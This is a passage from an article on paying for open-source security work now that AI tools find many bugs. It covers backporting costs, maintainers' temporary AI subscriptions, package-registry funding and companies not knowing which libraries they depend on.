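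The human work in backporting costs much less. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, the estimated 75 to 447 hours for the kernel fixes would cost between $15,000 and $89,000. A company with 45 developers could cover the higher figure by meeting the pledge for one year. It would still have to find someone able to do the work, and the models and the maintainers' time would cost extra.

Patch the Planet covers maintainers' own AI costs only temporarily. When the six months of ChatGPT Pro end, a maintainer who has come to rely on it for sorting reports will have to find another way to pay for it or go back to sorting them by hand. Brooks's remark about the token bill applies to maintainers as well as contributors.

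The services that distribute open-source software need money too. Miricioiu says the Python Software Foundation doesn't receive enough to cover its rising infrastructure costs, even though it runs something as critical as PyPI. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud service Azure, chairs the board of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. In OpenSSF's *Balancing AI and Software Security with Mark Russinovich* (2026), he discusses paying for package registries as one of the group's priorities. He also calls for a "rolling Y2K" effort to repair the bugs that AI finds, comparing it with the worldwide work on date errors before 2000. Companies paid for much of that work because they knew the bugs were in their own systems and they faced a fixed deadline.

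Companies often don't know which open-source projects they depend on. When Miricioiu asked them to pay their maintainers, some asked who those maintainers were. He began scanning their software to find out, but the scans missed some libraries. A product may contain a library in compiled form, for example, without listing it anywhere. The hotel company in the minical example likewise can't pay Ana or install her fix until somebody discovers that her library is in its check-in screens.
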